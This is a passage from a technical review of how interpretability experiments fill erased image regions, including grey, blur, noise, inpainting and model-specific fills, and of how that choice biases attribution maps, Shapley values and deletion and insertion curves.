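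Agarwal and Nguyen describe LIME's fill as plain grey, while Sokol and Flach, like *REVEX*, describe it as the average colour of each superpixel. The choice of fill can greatly change a classifier's output. Sokol and Flach took a photograph that a classifier labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83% and filled every segment except one. The probability fell to 9% with black, but only to 77% with each segment's average colour.

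The second result shows that averaging removed very little of what the classifier was using. Neighbouring segments have slightly different average colours, so the dog's main edges survive in the filled picture. A segment that was already nearly uniform, such as a blurred background, hardly changes. Smaller segments make the problem worse because they tend to be more uniform, and if each segment were a single pixel, the fill would change nothing. The 9% is harder to interpret because black removes the dog but may also add evidence for other classes.

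"Local mean" sometimes refers to the average colour of the whole image rather than of the region. Picard and colleagues use the term this way, and *Mask What Matters* has a similar fill. For a small region, this fill retains less of the erased content than the region's own average would, but it still gives some information about the scene, such as green for a meadow or blue for the sea.

A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, and the standard deviation σ sets how far the averaging reaches. It removes fur, stripes and small text, but a red car still shows as a red blob. Tokas and colleagues blur the whole image before copying the blurred version into the masked area, so colours from just outside the region can also leak into it.

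The information that survives blurring is often enough for a classifier to recognize the image. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred entire images with σ = 10 pixels, the correct class still had an average probability of 0.32 over 2,000 images, compared with 0.001 for a random guess on ImageNet. Jain and colleagues also used σ = 10 but limited the averaging to a window of 21 by 21 pixels. This window cuts the Gaussian off after about one standard deviation on each side, so their blur is weaker than a full Gaussian blur with the same σ. Comparing blur across studies therefore requires the window size as well as σ.

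*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) measures how much a vision transformer gains from a blurred background. The method finds a small set of pixels that should be enough to preserve the network's summary of an image. When the other pixels were filled with grey, the summary's cosine similarity to the original averaged 0.740 over ten images (1 means identical). With a blurred copy of the image instead, it averaged 0.918. This comparison favours blur because the method chose its pixels using a blurred background, but the gap still shows how much those pixels depended on the coarse colours and shapes around them.

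Shuffling the region's pixels preserves the amount of each colour but destroys the arrangement. This makes it a fair test of whether a unit relies on the shape of a stop sign, but it can't show whether the unit relies on the red. Picard and colleagues shuffle pixels either across the image or within a small area. They also scramble the image's frequencies, changing either the strengths or the positions of the waves that make up the picture.

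To test whether a model relies on colour, Tokas and colleagues rotate every hue in the region by 180 degrees and keep the saturation and brightness the same. Red becomes cyan, while most edges and textures stay in place. Black, white and grey have no hue to rotate, so this fill would barely change a zebra.

### Does a bigger drop mean that more has gone?

Agarwal and Nguyen compared several fills on 1,000 photographs of birds. They used a segmentation model to outline each bird, filled the outlined area, and tested Inception-v3. Its accuracy was 92.3% on the original images, 26.4% after blurring the bird, 13.3% after filling it with grey, 8.9% after a generative model repainted the area, and 4.4% after filling it with noise.

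They take lower accuracy as a sign that a fill removes more of the bird's distinguishing features. This is reasonable for blur, which leaves some of the bird in the picture. But grey and noise both replace every pixel of the bird and leave the same outline and background, so they remove the same amount of the bird. The gap between 13.3% for grey and 4.4% for noise must come from how the classifier responds to the two fills. Grey may resemble some of the birds, or noise may disrupt the classifier's use of the outline and background. An experimenter who picked the fill with the largest drop in accuracy would choose noise, even though it removes no more of the bird than grey does.

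Tokas and colleagues instead choose among their fills using SigLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in a shared space. For each image, they subtract the filled version's vector from the original's and choose the fill whose difference points most nearly in the concept's direction. If the concept is "smiling", for example, the change from original to filled image should resemble the loss of a smile as closely as possible.

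This is a better criterion than the size of the drop because it penalises changes unrelated to the concept. However, it measures those changes in SigLIP, and the model under test may respond differently to the same patch. Their main check can't resolve this. They compared their scores with reference scores obtained by blacking out labelled regions, so the reference scores include any error that the black fill causes.

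### Integrated gradients and the colour of the baseline

Integrated gradients, the attribution method that Sturmfels and colleagues studied in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, fades gradually from its reference image b to the real image x and accumulates the gradients along the way. The score of pixel i is

Aᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the reference image to 1 at the real one. The reason for following this path is that a confident classifier's output may hardly change in response to small changes in the real image, so the gradient there can be close to zero even for pixels that matter. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(b), the total difference between the two outputs. For the linear model above, the gradient is simply the weight, so the scores are the same as the drops in the table.

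The first factor, xᵢ − bᵢ, is why black pixels score zero against a black reference image. Sturmfels and colleagues show that pixels of any other colour also score zero when the reference image is entirely that colour. They also extend their blood sugar example to a patient whose level is zero. With a baseline of zero, blood sugar gets no credit for the model's prediction of high risk, although such a level would be fatal.

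They tried four other baselines on Inception V4, another CNN:

- The *maximum distance* baseline gives each pixel the valid value furthest from its real one. The difference is never zero, but the baseline is a kind of crude negative that contains a lot of information about the original.
- A blurred copy of the image gives low scores to pixels that resemble their neighbours, so it favours fine detail.
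- Uniform noise has no fixed colour to be blind to, but some of its pixels will match the real ones by chance.
- Gaussian noise centred on the real image has the same problem with chance matches.

Averaging the scores over many random baselines reduces the effect of chance matches. Erion and colleagues' method, *expected gradients*, does this and can use real training images as the baselines. It needs more samples to give stable scores, and the experimenter still has to decide which distribution represents absence. Sturmfels and colleagues note that for a constant colour, it isn't obvious which colours to average over.

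Averaging also helps less when the model is close to linear. In the linear example, averaging over all training inputs gives the same scores as the mean fill, 0.2 and 0.8. A feature at its average value still scores zero because its positive and negative differences cancel. They may not cancel in a real network, where the gradient changes along each path.

Sturmfels and colleagues compared the baselines with a top-k ablation test on 1,000 correctly classified images, using either the mean colour or a blur as the fill. Baselines made of training images or uniform noise did better than most of the others. The blurred baseline did as well as these when the test also used blur, which suggests that an attribution map can score better when it is tested with the fill that produced it. Picard and colleagues later found that rankings of attribution methods also change with the fill.

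### Removing information without straying from the training data

Picard and colleagues propose that a fill should remove as much meaningful information as possible and keep the filled image close to the model's training data. They measure both properties with respect to the model.

To measure removal, they track how far the energy of the *logits* falls as the fill gradually replaces the image. Logits are the raw class scores that a network computes before converting them into probabilities, and these scores tend to be large when the network detects strong evidence for a class.

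They measure distance from the training data using Deep-kNN with k = 1. This method passes the training images through the network and stores the internal feature vector of each. It then computes the filled image's feature vector and finds its distance to the nearest stored vector. A large distance means no training image produced similar features, so the filled image counts as off-distribution.

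Picard and colleagues tested 11 fills, mainly on a ResNet-50: zero, the dataset's mean and median colours, the image's own mean colour, a random colour, two kinds of noise, two kinds of shuffling and two kinds of frequency scrambling. The fills that removed more information pushed the images further from the training data, so none did well on both measures. The researchers explain that a fill which ignores the rest of the image breaks up its structure. Fills that preserve more of that structure also preserve more of the evidence.

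Blur wasn't among the 11, although it is an obvious candidate for a compromise. A low removal score can mean either that the fill left evidence behind or that it added some, and an experimenter might want to distinguish the two. For example, a black patch contains nothing of the original, but if it leads the network to predict "maze" with confidence, the logits stay large and the fill scores badly.

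Picard and colleagues think this is appropriate, because evidence for the wrong class also makes a fill unsuitable as a blank. They argue that a model should give every class nearly the same logit when an image is made entirely of fill. When they tested the ResNet on eight such images, it confidently predicted a class for most of them.

### A fill made for one model

They conclude that experimenters have been choosing fills that look empty to people, but that a fill should be empty for the model being tested. They also want the fill to be independent of the image, partly because a fill generated from the surroundings can recreate the clue that the experimenter meant to remove.

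To make such a fill, they adapt *feature visualisation*, which normally adjusts an image until it strongly activates some part of a network. Their version tries to switch off all the activations in the penultimate layer, the last one before the logits. They start by treating an image as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position. The strengths r are fixed at the averages for the dataset, which keeps the balance of coarse and fine detail similar to that of real photographs. An optimiser then adjusts the positions θ to minimise

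‖h(T(r, θ))‖²

where T builds an image from the waves and h gives the penultimate activations for that image. The last layer computes the logits as Wh + c, with learned weights W and constants c. If h reaches zero, only c remains, and the logits no longer depend on anything in the image.

The experimenter then copies parts of the finished image into the erased regions. Picard and colleagues made one such image for each of nine ImageNet models, and the images varied greatly with the model's architecture, training data and augmentation. By their two measures, the new fill offers a better trade-off than existing fills, removing more information while staying closer to the training data.

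They acknowledge that the optimiser may not find the best image. The problem is non-convex, so the search can get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Two runs might then produce different fills for the same model, and it would be worth checking whether both fills give a similar activation drop.

The evidence of success is also somewhat circular. The optimiser pushes the penultimate activations towards zero, which directly reduces the part of the logits that depends on the image. This also limits the distance to the training data because, as Picard and colleagues point out, a zero vector can be no further from its nearest neighbour than the length of the shortest training vector. The method therefore comes close to guaranteeing good scores on both measures, at least when the fill covers the whole image. Those scores don't show that using the fill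 identifies what a model relies on more accurately. Testing that would require a model whose reliance is already known.

The fill is also less suitable for testing a single unit than for testing a classifier's output, because an image that barely activates the penultimate layer can still activate many units in earlier layers, possibly including the one under test. The network may also respond to a fragment of the image placed inside a photograph, because the fragment has new edges and surroundings, and the optimisation only suppressed responses to the whole image.

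## Filling the gap with generated content

Grey, noise and blur all leave a visible patch, and even a fill made for a particular model has the same content in every hole. *Inpainting* means filling a hole with content that matches its surroundings, so that a bird on a branch is replaced by more branch and leaves. The result looks like a photograph, so a network should respond to it much as it responds to its training images. But the fill depends on the rest of the picture and on what the generative model has learned about which things appear together.

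### Averaging over what could have been there

Suppose an experimenter knows the surroundings s of an erased region but not its content r. The natural estimate of a unit's activation is then an average over everything the region could plausibly contain:

E[a(x')] = Σᵣ p(r | s) · a(s, r)

Here p(r | s) is the probability of content r given the surroundings s, and a(s, r) is the activation for the image that combines the two. A flat grey patch hardly affects the result because it is unlikely in most places.

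Nobody can compute this sum for an image because even a small region has too many possible contents. Instead, the experimenter draws samples from a generative model and averages the unit's responses to them. A single sample takes less computation but gives a noisy estimate. Suppose a dog detector has an activation of 8 for a dog on a lawn and 1 for the lawn alone. The experimenter erases the dog, but the end of a lead remains visible, so the region would contain a dog 30% of the time and only grass otherwise. The average activation is 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.1, a drop of 4.9. One repainted image gives a drop of either 0 or 7. The standard deviation of the estimated drop is about 3.2 for one sample and 1.0 for the average of ten.

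The experimenter has to average the activations rather than the images. A blended image of a dog and a lawn is the kind of unrealistic input that inpainting was meant to avoid.

### Sampling small patches

In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) applied this average to image classifiers. They built on a 2008 method by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, which treats every feature as independent of the others. For images, this means pasting in patches from the same position in other photographs. Zintgraf and colleagues call this *marginal sampling* and compare it with *conditional sampling*, where the replacement has to fit its surroundings.

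Their method slides a window of 10 by 10 pixels over the image, with a larger window of 14 by 14 around it. A multivariate normal distribution, which describes how nearby pixels vary together, generates ten replacements for the inner window based on the frame of pixels around it. The classifier processes all ten versions, and the average of its probabilities estimates p(c | x without the patch), where c is the class. The patch's score is the *weight of evidence*,

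log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | x without the patch)

where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p). If erasing a patch lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.5, the odds fall from 9 to 1 and the score is about 3.2. The windows overlap, so each pixel receives the average score of all the windows that covered it. For a unit inside the network, Zintgraf and colleagues use the plain difference in activation, which is the activation drop. With this approach they found a feature map in the middle of GoogLeNet, a CNN, that responds mostly to animals' eyes.

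They saw no significant difference when they used more than ten samples. This is plausible for such small patches, because the surrounding pixels leave little doubt about what lies inside. Ten samples may not be enough for a larger region, such as one containing a whole dog.

Conditional sampling also gives high scores only to pixels that matter to the classifier and are hard to predict from their neighbours. In a photograph of a saxophone, marginal sampling gave high scores to pixels that were easy to predict, while conditional sampling gave more targeted results. Zintgraf and colleagues count this as an improvement because a predictable pixel is redundant. Researchers still disagree about whether it is an improvement, and the answer depends on what the experimenter wants to know.

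The method took 20 to 70 minutes per image, depending on the network. *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (2018) criticises this slowness and points out that a distribution based on a local patch ignores the wider scene. This limitation is also an advantage, because a model that uses only the nearest two pixels can continue some fur but can't predict a missing head from a dog's body.

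### Learning which pixels to keep

Erasing a whole object requires a stronger generator. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) used a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), whose generator is trained against a second network that is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. Their method, FIDO, also learns the mask instead of sliding a window. Each pixel's probability of staying visible starts at one half. At each step, FIDO draws a batch of random masks, fills the hidden pixels, measures the classifier's score for the class, and adjusts the probabilities using the gradient. After 300 steps, or about a minute on one graphics processor, the probabilities form the attribution map.

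FIDO can search for the smallest region whose replacement lowers the class score the most (deletion) or the smallest region that keeps the score high when the generator fills in everything else (preservation). Chang and colleagues used preservation for most experiments because deletion produced more artefacts. They suspect deletion is too easy, since a fill can lower the score by accidentally resembling any of the 999 other classes.

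They then tried six fills on 50,000 ImageNet images. Lower is better in both columns of the table. The localisation error is the share of images where a box around the highlighted pixels does not match a box people drew around the object. To compute the saliency metric, they crop the image to the highlighted box, enlarge the crop and classify it. The metric is lower when the crop is small and the right class still gets a high probability.

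| Fill used by FIDO | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Noise | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby visible pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Variational autoencoder (another generative model) | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| GAN | 57.0% | −0.021 |

The GAN has the best saliency score and the worst localisation error. A centred box covering half of every image would have an error of only 46.9%. Chang and colleagues argue that the labelled boxes are a poor standard because the GAN's maps pick out small areas, including useful context such as the net around a fish.

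A less favourable explanation is that a goose's neck may be enough to keep the score high under the preservation goal because the generator can paint the rest of the goose. The map would then highlight the pixels the generator needs, and the classifier might need others. Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021) make this objection in *GANMEX*, arguing that maps from a pre-trained generator reflect the generator more than the classifier. The saliency metric provides some evidence against this, because its crops come from the original photographs and contain no generated pixels. The highlighted boxes therefore contain strong evidence for the class, even if the GAN partly influences the exact choice of pixels.

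FIDO also gave poor maps with fewer than four samples per step. Chang and colleagues attribute this to noisy gradients, though some of the noise must come from the random masks.

### Changing only the fill

FIDO introduced both a new fill and a new way of choosing masks. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen made a cleaner comparison by taking three methods and replacing only the fill with inpainted content. Two of the methods, the sliding grey square and LIME, already existed. The third, MP2, is their simplified version of Fong and Vedaldi's blurring method. MP2 grows a blurred area until the class probability falls to chance. They used the same GAN as Chang and colleagues and tested a ResNet-50 on 2,000 ImageNet photographs.

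| Method and fill | Localisation error | Deletion score | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding square, grey | 41.9% | 0.200 | 0.377 |
| Sliding square, inpainted | 39.0% | 0.177 | 0.312 |
| LIME, grey | 28.1% | 0.136 | 0.119 |
| LIME, inpainted | 26.6% | 0.117 | 0.116 |
| MP2, blur | 24.4% | 0.153 | 0.089 |
| MP2, inpainted | 24.0% | 0.131 | 0.054 |

The deletion score is the average class probability as one erases an image's pixels, starting with the most important, so a lower score is again better. Inpainting gave better results in all nine comparisons, though several gains are small. The deletion test replaces pixels with zeros, which should, if anything, favour the maps made with grey.

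Cases where the square misses the object give more direct evidence that inpainting reduces bias. Across 1,000 images, a grey square of 53 by 53 pixels outside the object's box changed the class probability by an average of 0.09, compared with 0.04 for an inpainted one. Some of the remaining 0.04 may be a proper response to lost background, but the extra 0.05 most likely comes from the grey. LIME's altered images show a similar improvement. The classifier labelled about a fifth of them as jigsaw puzzles, mazes or hen-of-the-woods (a fungus) when the superpixels were grey, but its labels were spread almost evenly when they were inpainted.

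One photograph of a freight car shows both the benefit and the risk of inpainting. The classifier gave "freight car" a probability of 0.832 on the original photograph. Greying out much of the background lowered this to 0.003, even though the car was still in view, while inpainting the same areas instead gave 0.898. When part of the car itself was erased, the probability was 0.391 with a grey square and 0.840 with inpainting. The generator had completed the car, so the higher probability doesn't show that the erased part is unimportant to the classifier.

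The generator can also add objects. Agarwal and Nguyen kept only the bird in 50 photographs and used the GAN to fill in the background, as FIDO's preservation goal requires. It produced backgrounds with feathers and beaks pasted in, because it had learned to fill holes inside pictures, not to generate a setting for a lone object. When they erased the bird and kept the background, the results looked realistic. Unlike Chang and colleagues, Agarwal and Nguyen therefore prefer the deletion goal. MP2 with inpainting did better than FIDO on all their measures.

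### Repainting tumours as healthy tissue

A *diffusion model* generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Afshar, Hashembeiki and colleagues (2024) used one in *IBO* to erase tumours from microscope images of lymph nodes. They trained it only on normal tissue, so whatever it generated should look healthy.

They filled holes with a procedure called RePaint. At each step, it keeps the model's output inside the hole and restores the original tissue everywhere else, with noise added to match the step. The two parts may fit together badly at first, so RePaint repeatedly adds some noise to the whole image and removes it again to make the new tissue fit the old.

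The classifier was a ResNet-50 that distinguished tumour from normal tissue with 98.6% accuracy. For 100 tumour images, Afshar and colleagues made heat maps with seven attribution methods related to GradCAM. They divided each heat map into five bands of importance, then repainted the image regions in the top four bands one after another and recorded the tumour probability after each. If the heat map is good, the probability should fall quickly. They repeated the test with five other fills, including black, mean colour and blur.

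Afshar and colleagues first measured how much each fill changed the image using *LPIPS*, a distance between two images based on the internal features of a pre-trained network. When the most important band was erased, the distance from the original was 0.038 for repainting, 0.070 for blur and 0.111 for black. When all four bands were erased, the distances were 0.218, 0.390 and 0.557, respectively. They interpret a low distance as a sign that the image stays close to the training data.

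Agarwal and Nguyen also used LPIPS, but they interpret a high distance from the original image as a sign that the bird has gone, which makes noise the best of their fills. Afshar and colleagues treat a low distance as better, so an unchanged image would score best even though the tumour is still there. A distance from the original can't separate how much a fill removes from how unnatural it looks, so neither set of scores can show which fill is better.

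In the second evaluation, Afshar and colleagues ranked the attribution methods by how well their heat maps overlapped with the expert-marked tumour masks that come with the images. They treated this ranking as the ground truth and checked which fill came closest to reproducing it.

| Attribution method | Overlap with tumour | Rank by overlap | Rank with repainting | Rank with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
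| Full-Grad | 0.6896 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.6482 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.6467 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.6464 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Score-CAM | 0.6452 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.6439 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.4257 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Repainting put five of the seven methods in the correct rank, and no other fill put more than three. Afshar and colleagues report this as an increase in precision from 42% to 71%. But every fill correctly ranked Full-Grad first and Eigen-CAM last, so repainting's advantage comes entirely from the middle five, whose overlaps differ by at most 0.0043 on a test of 100 images. A random ordering of those five would put at least three in the correct rank about one time in eleven.

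Even a clear win would not show that a method finds what the classifier used, because the masks only mark where the tumour is. If the classifier relied on a change in the tissue next to the tumour, or on a staining artefact, an accurate heat map would overlap poorly with the mask and rank near the bottom. The classifier is 98.6% accurate, so it probably uses the tumour in most images, but this is the kind of assumption that erasure is meant to test.

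The tumour probability also fell more slowly with repainting. For Full-Grad, the area under the probability curve was 0.53 with repainting and 0.37 with mean colour. The flat colour may itself have lowered the probability, as the grey square did for objects it didn't cover. The repainted tissue may also have contained traces of the surrounding tumour, since RePaint adapts the new tissue to whatever remains visible.

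### Snow replaced by snow

The completed freight car is a chance result from one picture, but Picard and colleagues describe a case where a good inpainter would fail systematically. They adapt an example from the LIME paper, in which a classifier uses snow to tell huskies from wolves. Suppose a model recognises a husky only by the snow behind it. An accurate attribution map ranks the snow first, so the experimenter erases it. The inpainter then fills the hole with more snow because snow fits the rest of the scene, and the model's output hardly changes.

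The result can be misleading. Suppose the model's husky score is 10 times the fraction of the image that shows snow, and snow covers 60% of the photograph and the dog 40%. The original score is then 6.

| Erased region | Score after inpainting | Drop | Score after grey fill | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Dog | 10 | −4 | 6 | 0 |

With inpainting, the generator fills both regions with snow, so the snow appears irrelevant and the dog appears to count against "husky". The grey fill gives the right answer for both regions. A real network can't be expected to ignore grey as this model does, but the example shows that a realistic fill can be worse than a crude one.

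A better generator makes the problem worse because it reconstructs the erased content more accurately. In another of Picard and colleagues' examples, one attribution method selected pixels scattered at random and another selected them in a more structured pattern. A diffusion model restored nearly the same picture from both, so a useless map and a possibly good one would get the same deletion score. Picard and colleagues conclude that image-dependent fills are not yet reliable enough for evaluating attribution methods, though they say future ones might be.

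The generator is less likely to restore the concept if the experimenter specifies what the new image must show. Afshar and colleagues did this by training on healthy tissue alone. Shih and colleagues do it with a target class, so that they can ask why a model chose "apple" and not "orange". They look for the image x̃ that minimises

‖x − x̃‖ − log R(x̃) − log Sₜ(x̃)

where R is the probability that the image is realistic and Sₜ is the classifier's own probability for the target class t. The three terms keep the new image close to the original, realistic, and convincing to the classifier as a member of the other class. They train a GAN to produce such images, with the classifier as a fixed part of the training. When they left the classifier out, the resulting attributions failed a standard check, which is that an explanation should change when one replaces the model's weights with random numbers.

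This should help with the husky example. A classifier that relies on snow won't assign the picture to another class until the snow is gone, so the generator has to remove it. However, the GAN may edit any part of the image, which makes it a poor tool for testing one chosen region, and every new classifier requires a new GAN.

### True to the model or true to the data?

In one sense, the inpainter's result for the snow was right, because seeing the snow adds little information if the rest of the photograph already makes it nearly certain. Researchers who work on *Shapley values* have argued about this for years. A Shapley value credits each feature with the average change in a model's output when that feature becomes known, over all possible orders of revealing the features. Calculating it requires an output for inputs where only some features are known, so it also runs into the missingness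 problem.

The two main conventions draw the unknown features from different distributions. The conditional (or *observational*) convention uses their distribution given the known features, as an ideal inpainter would. The *interventional* convention uses their overall distribution, regardless of the known features, as Zintgraf and colleagues did in marginal sampling. A fixed grey fill is also independent of the known features, but it always uses the same value, which may never occur in the data.

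To see the difference, treat the husky photograph as two yes-or-no features. Half of all photographs contain snow, half contain a husky, and the two features agree 90% of the time. The model outputs 1 if there is snow and 0 if there isn't, and ignores the husky completely. For a photograph with both, the expected outputs are:

| Known features | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
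| Husky only | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Snow only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under the conditional convention, revealing the husky first raises the output by 0.4, and revealing it second adds nothing. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.2, and the value for snow is 0.3. The model doesn't use the husky, but the husky gets two-fifths of the credit because it predicts snow. Under the interventional convention, the values are 0 for the husky and 0.5 for snow.

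An ordinary erasure test makes a different mistake here, because it almost misses the snow, the one feature that the model uses. The test starts from the full photograph and removes one feature. With the conditional fill, erasing the snow lowers the output only to 0.9. Repainting the husky leaves the snow in place and the output at 1, so the husky gets no credit. The husky can get false credit in methods such as LIME, which hide many regions at once and may leave the dog as the generator's only clue to the background.

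Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional convention is the right way to drop a feature. They rely on Judea Pearl's distinction between observing that a variable has some value and setting it to that value. An experimenter who wants to know what causes a model's output can set its inputs freely, regardless of how snow and huskies are related in the world. They add that SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values, is based in theory on conditional expectations but uses interventional ones as an approximation. They argue that SHAP's theory should also use interventional expectations, and that other researchers have been trying to "improve" SHAP in the wrong direction.

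Critics of the interventional convention object to the images it produces. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) cites Aas and colleagues, who found that interventional values can be misleading when features are strongly correlated. In the husky example, the convention pairs huskies and snow at random, so the two are mismatched half the time instead of 10% of the time. This doesn't cause problems for the toy model, but a real network may respond erratically to combinations that were rare in its training data. In Anders and colleagues' bank example, filling in an applicant's tax from the known income restores the true value and leaves the score unchanged, while filling in an unrelated tax figure moves the score by hundreds of points.

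*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice between interventional and conditional values should depend on the application. Interventional values are true to the model because they credit only the features it uses, and conditional values are true to the data because they respect how features occur together. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a controversy. It also lists Aas and colleagues as a source for the interventional side, although they criticised that side, so the terms continue to cause confusion. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) recommends interventional values for models that use few features and conditional values for strongly correlated inputs. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, which may explain why inpainting appeals to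 people who work with images.

Whether a unit relies on a concept is a question about the model, which favours Janzing and colleagues' position. A unit that detects snow should get full credit for it, even if the snow is easy to guess from the dog. But pasting in unrelated patches brings back the hard edges and strange combinations that inpainting avoids. A reasonable compromise is to sample from p(r | s, the concept is absent), so that the fill suits its surroundings but can't contain the concept. Afshar and colleagues' generator comes close to this for tumours. This approach requires training images without the concept, or some other way of keeping it out of the fill, and the experimenter must have the right concept in mind. If the experimenter thinks a snow detector detects huskies, they will ask for a background without a dog, and the generator will still fill the region with snow.

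## Deletion and insertion curves

Agarwal and Nguyen's deletion scores and Afshar and colleagues' falling tumour probabilities both come from tests that erase an image in stages. Researchers mainly use these tests to compare attribution maps. If a map correctly ranks regions by how much the model relies on them, erasing the highest-ranked regions first should make the model's output fall quickly. But each stage adds more fill to the image, so missingness bias can distort the comparison.

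### How to compute the curves

To draw a deletion curve for one image, the experimenter:

1. computes an attribution map for the class of interest and ranks the pixels or regions from the highest score to the lowest;
2. runs the model on the intact image and records the class probability;
3. replaces the next group of pixels in the ranking with the fill, then runs the model again and records the new probability;
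4. repeats step 3 until the fill covers the whole image;
5. plots the probability against the fraction erased and calculates the area under the curve.

A small area under the deletion curve indicates a better map, because the probability fell early. An insertion curve starts from an all-fill image and restores the original pixels, again from the top of the ranking. Here a large area is better, because a few highly ranked pixels were enough to bring the probability back up. Both tests also work with a unit's activation in place of the class probability.

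Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph, and an experimenter erases the photograph in four equal stages, once in the order given by an attribution map and once in random order.

| Fraction erased | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.369 |
| Random order | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.411 |

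To get the area, average each pair of neighbouring values and multiply by the width of a stage. For the first row this gives

0.25 × (0.75 + 0.45 + 0.20 + 0.075) = 0.369

If the probability had never fallen, the area would have been 0.9. The map's order reduces it by 0.531, to 0.369, but a random order, which uses no information about the model, reduces it by 0.489, to 0.411. That is 92% of the map's reduction, so the map's ranking contributes only the remaining 0.042.

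Not all of that 92% is missingness bias, since random erasure removes parts of the dog too. Still, a deletion score means little without a random order for comparison, and a random order sometimes scores better than an attribution method, as it did against GradCAM in Wang and Wang's test.

### From flipped pixels to RISE

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) presented an early general version of the test in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. As far as they knew, nobody had yet asked how to judge a heat map's quality objectively. They extended a procedure that Bach and colleagues had designed for binary images. A binary pixel has only one other value, so an experimenter can flip it without choosing a fill, and many researchers still call the test *pixel flipping*. Extending it to colour photographs made the choice of fill part of the test, because a colour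 pixel can be replaced with many different values.

Samek and colleagues compared three kinds of heat map on three collections of photographs. The first shows the size of the gradient at each pixel. The second uses Zeiler and Fergus's method of tracing activations back to the image. The third, *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), divides the output among the units of the layer below according to their contributions, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. LRP, which all five researchers had helped to develop, did best.

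Some evidence is hard to erase, as one of their examples shows. In a picture of a handwritten 3, the heat map highlights the middle bar and also the gap on the left, where an 8 would have a stroke. The gap is already background, so erasing it with a matching fill changes nothing, and ranking it highly does not improve the map's score.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced the deletion and insertion metrics in the form described above. They wanted to avoid judging maps by labelled boxes, which penalise a map for correctly highlighting context such as the road under a car. They compared their own method with three others on ImageNet, and these are the results for a ResNet-50:

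| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| GradCAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |

RISE also came first on both metrics for VGG-16. It needed 8,000 randomly masked copies of each image for the ResNet and 4,000 for VGG-16. Petsiuk and colleagues did not include a random-order baseline, so it isn't clear how much of each deletion score would have come from erasing pixels in any order.

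### Why grey for deletion and blur for insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues used different fills for deletion and insertion. Restoring pixels to a plain canvas creates new outlines, and they warn that an oval piece of a photograph could then look like a printed balloon. A blurred canvas removes most of the fine detail without putting sharp edges around the restored pieces. It also raised every method's insertion score, so they used it for the insertion test.

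For deletion, they found blur too weak because a good classifier can often fill in the missing details of a small blurred region, so they used a constant value instead. Their pseudocode sets this value to zero, which is grey or black depending on the normalisation.

Both arguments are sensible, but both choices also make the scores look better without making them more accurate. Many classifiers can partly recognise a blurred image, so an insertion curve that starts from blur may start high whichever map is being tested. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues write that "the aim is to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". If a classifier mistakes grey patches for a jigsaw puzzle, even a poor map will fool it quickly and get a good deletion score.

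*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, uses a simple inpainting algorithm for pixel flipping to avoid visible artefacts. In its comparison, integrated gradients made the output fall fastest at first, but the curve then levelled off. The review links this to adversarial examples, in which small changes to an image have a large effect on the output. The area under the curve can't show such a difference in shape, so the curve is worth looking at as well.

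### Deletion rankings change with the fill

Picard and colleagues ran the largest test of how much the fill matters. They used deletion to score more than 15 attribution methods for a ResNet-50 on 2,000 ImageNet images, using the 11 fills described earlier. The ranking of the methods changed greatly from one fill to another, so a researcher who wanted to recommend a particular method could often improve its position by changing the fill.

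Picard and colleagues argue that insertion is less reliable than deletion, even though it gave much more stable rankings. They used Deep-kNN to measure how far the image was from the training data at each stage. On average, about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while about 80% of the deletion score came from images much closer to it.

The invented deletion curve shows how this can happen. Its first two stages contribute 0.300 of the total area of 0.369, or 81%, because the probability is high only while much of the photograph is intact. Insertion starts with only fill, and a successful map raises the probability while most of the image is still fill, so much of the area under the insertion curve comes from images that are mostly fill.

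The exact figure of 80% depends partly on how the area is added up. Picard and colleagues start from the first stage, which has the emptiest images for insertion and the most complete ones for deletion. None of their fills was a blur, so the result may not fully apply to insertion as Petsiuk and colleagues designed it.

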